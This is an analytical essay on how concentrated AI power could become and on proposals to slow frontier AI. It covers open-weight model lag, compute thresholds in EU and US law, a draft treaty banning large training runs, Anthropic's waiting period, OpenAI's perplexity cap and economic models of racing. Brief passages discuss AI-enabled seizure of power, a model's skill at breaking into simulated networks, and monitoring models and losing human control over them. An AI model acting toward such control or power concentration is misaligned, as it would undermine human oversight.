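A small group has exclusive access only until others have something similar. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model released by then and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the world's best model.

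The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag may therefore be longer than the estimated four months. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking, where a lead could be especially dangerous.

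Even a seven-month lead is short for a lasting monopoly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Chinese companies develop both models, so China is not far behind despite having about 5% of the world's chips.

Followers can also spend much less on training. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI lists Kimi's training compute at about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok, 86 times as much. At 40% of peak speed and the roughly $6 an hour that Anthropic pays per H100-equivalent at Colossus 1, the computing would cost about $12 million for Kimi and about $1 billion for Grok,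 excluding staff and failed experiments.

In the same data, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were also within about 4 points of one another, less than the uncertainty in their scores. An executive who tried to seize power with one of these models would face opponents with models of similar ability.

Access to similar models does not give everyone similar power, however. An opposition group that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. If the government has a hundred times as many chips, it can run a hundred times as many instances of the same model. Falling prices let the group run more instances each year, but they do the same for the government. Open-weight models therefore weaken a monopoly on capable AI but do little to prevent one group from controlling most of the labour that AI performs.

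### Why a few months could be enough

The same lag becomes a larger gap in ability if AI progress accelerates. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader's advantage is

*R* = *G*^(*L*/12).

Twice the usual pace turns tenfold annual growth into a hundredfold, because the growth that used to take two years now fits into one.

| Pace of progress | Growth per year | Advantage with a 4-month lag | Advantage with a 7-month lag |
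|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10× | 2.2× | 3.8× |
| Twice as fast | 100× | 4.6× | 15× |
| Three times as fast | 1,000× | 10× | 56× |

The table assumes that followers stay the same number of months behind. They might catch up faster by stealing a model or learning from its answers, or fall further behind if the leader kept its best models for its own research.

The harm a lead can do also depends on how quickly the leader can use it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so an owner with a four-month lead in hacking could attack many organisations before they had an equally good model to defend themselves. Four months would not be enough to build a robot army, unless AI had already made factories much faster.

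## Legal thresholds and proposed limits on computing power

A government that fears powerful AI or its owners can try to limit the compute that goes into it. The European Union, California and New York already use training compute to identify models that need special scrutiny. Some researchers want a worldwide ban on large training runs. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on how quickly or how far AI should advance.

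### Why regulators count operations

Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and take place in buildings that Epoch AI can study by satellite.

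Developers can estimate compute before they train a model. A company that plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens can calculate that the run will take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can therefore act before the model exists, whereas the model's hacking skills can only be tested after it is built.

### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not carry systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add models below the threshold for other reasons,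 such as a large number of users.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10^25 FLOP | over 10^26 FLOP | over 10^26 FLOP |
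| Who has the fullest duties | any developer on the EU market | developers with revenue over $500 million a year | developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
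| Start | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

None of these laws forbids anyone to train a larger model. The two American laws mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong. Anthropic pays roughly $6 an hour per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the computing for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million, so a $1 million fine would add half a per cent to the cost. The federal government has no equivalent rule. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

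### How a fixed threshold ages

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start takes

*C* = 10^25 / 3^*t*

after *t* years. Three years later it needs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the European threshold. At $6 an hour the cost of the computing would fall from about $21 million to less than $800,000, even if chips became no cheaper. At the higher estimate of a factor of 6, the same capability would need only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

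Kimi K2.5 may already be an example of a capable model that falls below the European threshold. It scored about the same as Grok 4, but Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with less compute than the threshold.

A fixed threshold also catches more and more ordinary models. If the largest training runs kept growing by a factor of 4.2 each year, a model at the frontier when it crossed the threshold would, three years later, have used only 1/74 as much training compute as the leading models. Colossus 2 could now pass 10^25 FLOP in under two and a half hours. If regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, they would have to supervise even more developers, but raising it to follow the frontier would miss more of the efficient models. The Commission can change the European threshold, and California's technology department will recommend updates each year from 2027.

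### Compute that the thresholds miss

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, criticised this approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that small new models often outperform much larger old ones, so training compute is a poor guide to risk. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply by giving it tools, having it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. She recommended thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

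Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to such doubts in 2024 by arguing that regulators should use a threshold to choose which models to examine, then judge those models by further tests. This is a good defence of the rule for the very largest models, and most of the European duties do consist of further testing. It does not address dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

Inference compute is the largest gap in the legal thresholds. In AISI's tests, agents with larger token budgets completed much longer tasks without additional training. A typical successful attack on AISI's hardest network took GPT-6.2 Astra 73 million tokens. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it has 100 billion active parameters, those tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a 700,000th of the European threshold. Any limit on operations per run that was low enough to stop that attack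 would also stop a great deal of ordinary office work.

### A worldwide ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits than any existing law. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, used four to five times the upper limit, so the agreement would ban new training runs of that size.

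The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Running at 40% of peak speed, 16 of these chips need nine days to perform 10^22 operations and about two and a half years to perform 10^24. Someone cheating with one permitted cluster could therefore avoid supervision but would need years to break the main ban.

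Governments would have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence services, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first this would require physical access, because devices that could reliably report a chip's use are still at an early stage. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding a large training run from resident inspectors to getting a plane off a runway unseen by air-traffic control. This comparison is fair for known data centres, but finding unknown ones would be harder.

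Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better algorithms, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Without these restrictions, the cluster size that needs monitoring would shrink by a factor of 3 each year. The limit of 16 chips would fall below a single chip in about two and a half years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could interview many of them.

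The proposed limits would deprive people of the benefits of better models, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and a government could abuse its power to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive fairly soon. If AI progress would have slowed without the limits, the world would have accepted the surveillance for little gain.

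The draft also leaves existing chips in use, so a country that abandoned the agreement could quickly exceed its limits. A site like Colossus 2 could pass the ban's threshold in 14 minutes and complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in ten days. Destroying the chips and their factories would lengthen this breakout time to perhaps a decade, but Scher and colleagues preferred to keep today's AI available and rely on inspection and enforcement.

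A more serious problem is that the draft may already be too late. It is meant to halt training before anyone produces a model that can do great damage or automate much of AI research. The draft acknowledges that if such a model already exists, governments would have to control inference too, which is much more invasive. By August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended simulated network. A ban on new training would leave both models running.

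### Waiting before a new model does AI research

Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than pause it. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In his September essay (summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety work.

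In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as experimental. Work on safety and security is exempt. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has suggested a lag of nine months, according to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

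A wait does not stop research, because the company can carry on with its previous model. The effect depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose newer models double the speed of AI research every *d* months. If researchers always have to use models *w* months old, they work more slowly by a proportion of

1 − 2^(−*w*/*d*).

| Waiting period | Slowdown if research speed doubles once a year | Slowdown if it doubles every three months |
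|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 10% |
| 60 days | 11% | 37% |
| 90 days | 16% | 49% |
| 9 months | 41% | 88% |

The real slowdown would grow over time, since slower research also delays the next model. Even so, 14 days would hardly matter at the pace in the middle column. A waiting period is still useful because it slows research only slightly when AI adds little speed and more when AI adds a lot, which is when people most need time to check the AI.

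Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

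### Prediction error as a measure of pace

OpenAI has suggested a different quantity to limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that companies compare models by how well they predict text they have not seen. If a model gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

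A perfect predictor would score 0. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, e^(−*L*) is the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

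Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear next. So he wants companies to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can monitor models better, for example with a method that replaces reading a model's written reasoning.

A limit on perplexity would not become outdated as algorithms improve, as a FLOP threshold would, because a model that learns more from the same compute gets a better score. But it would not capture capabilities gained after pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scores almost the same as GPT-4, though nearly three years separate them. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had taught it to reason. A limit on perplexity alone would not have covered most of the company's progress in those years, and a developer that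 reached the limit could keep making its models more capable in the same way.

Companies would also struggle to compare scores. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that outsiders cannot see, and a model that splits text into longer tokens has fewer but harder guesses to make. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also raised the difficulty of comparing scores, while researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. OpenAI expects that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a limit that is slightly too loose could allow much more intelligent models.

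Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a broader version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

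Altman calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, but most of them are missing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the two men do not say where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal relies on an agreement among companies, while Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release.

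### What economic models of pacing find

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to calculate how much companies would slow down under different rules. In the model, three companies divide their compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, but the company that finishes first is more likely to win a large prize. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the extra danger.

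In the model, companies race from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They spend half of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If every company had to put a quarter of its compute into safety but could still race, the chance would fall only to 54%.

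Those figures imply a very strict rule. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and four times as much research compute doubles the pace of progress. If *x* is the share of compute for capability research, the race takes *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + (0.5/*x*)^0.5 × (2^1.5 − 1).

Halving the share to 25% lengthens the race only from 18 to 22 months. For *T* to reach 69, *x* has to fall to about 0.06%, so the companies would have to stop nearly all capability research at first and rely on growth in their computing power. This is closer to the pause that Amodei rejects than to a wait of 60 or 90 days.

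A company that adopted the rule alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down. The model also suggests that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed. Companies that published every discovery immediately would slow to the safe pace on their own, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and withhold much, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

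Gan's other models cover a single regulated company. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator promises both to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous. If safety research took 2.9 months to halve the danger, making the model safe enough would take about 17 months. A company that did this research first and then quickly completed the original programme could, in the best case, cut the total risk from 75% to 8% or less. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

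Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the chips for safety work should come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers, within a limited budget, lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. Taking them from capability research becomes cheaper when that research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. One leading company's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers.

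The 75%, the 18 months and the usefulness of safety research come from the AI Futures Project's judgements or from assumptions, so these results are not forecasts. A reader who thinks the danger is 1% has little reason to accept a 69-month race. The better-supported finding is that rivals who share a danger will go faster than is good for them as a group. It requires only that being first brings an advantage and that a disaster caused by one rival would also harm the others.

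### Chips that pile up during a pause

Opponents of a pause in AI research warn of a hardware overhang. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, and when it ended, companies would have so much compute that they could make years of progress in a sudden jump instead of gradually.

Gan's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much a one-year pause would delay the end of the race. Compute would quadruple during the pause, so research afterwards would run twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause. If the pause came at the start of the 18-month race, the race would then take about 11 months. It would end only about five months later than it would have without a pause, and people would have less time to react to each new model.

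A regulator could prevent a rush after a pause by limiting how much of the new compute goes to research. After a year's pause, an eighth of the larger stock does the same work as half of the old one, so a company could repeat the original schedule and use the rest for customers or safety. Chips might also accumulate more slowly during the pause, because companies buy them partly in the hope of selling better models. Neither point helps if the pause ends because governments no longer cooperate and each wants to get ahead, so the risk of a rush is a strong objection to a pause that could collapse, though a weak one to a planned slowdown.

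### Rivals who do not join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. They think the two governments together could persuade or force nearly everyone else to take part.

mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that the United States might be able to slow down alone, on the ground that no other country can produce a frontier model. The four-month lag of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, supports this only in part, because it is a measure of how long an American pause could last before others drew level. But followers learn from the leaders, so they might go more slowly once there was less to copy.

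Amodei proposes slowing the rivals too, by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China and by preventing the theft and copying of American models. This could allow time for a modest delay. It also makes a worldwide agreement harder to reach, because China would have to let foreign inspectors count its chips while the inspectors' own countries tried to limit its supply. So far the United States and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents, but not inspections.

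### Rules that suit the leaders

A rule can protect established companies from competition even if it also makes AI safer. The blog techtrenches.dev argues that Anthropic, which had just gone public in an $81 billion offering, can easily cover the costs of testing, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait, while a newcomer would face the same costs with much less money.

Amodei's law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, and the American state laws reserve their fullest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, so most small companies would avoid these requirements. A newcomer that can fund a frontier training run can probably afford the paperwork too. The wait could hurt the leaders most, because they gain the most from using their own best models for research.

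The critics have better evidence in a draft bill that, according to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress before Amodei's essay appeared. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. It would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. An Anthropic employee had already said that the company would revise the wording on state laws, but Congress has yet to see a bill with the speed limit.

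### Delays that outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the run begin, so techtrenches.dev concludes that outsiders have only the company's word for the six-week delay. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

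The 14-day rule is even harder to verify. A cloud provider can tell training from inference, but it cannot tell whether an agent is working on safety, which the rule permits, or on making the next model more capable. Gan adds that genuine safety research can also improve a model's abilities, so even an inspector with full access would have to make difficult judgements.

Evaluators inside the companies could check some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them access like an employee's, but according to thezvi, evaluators have received less because the companies have trade secrets to protect. A log of every job that used a new model in its first fourteen days would let an evaluator check Anthropic's rule, but publishing the log would show rivals what the company was working on.
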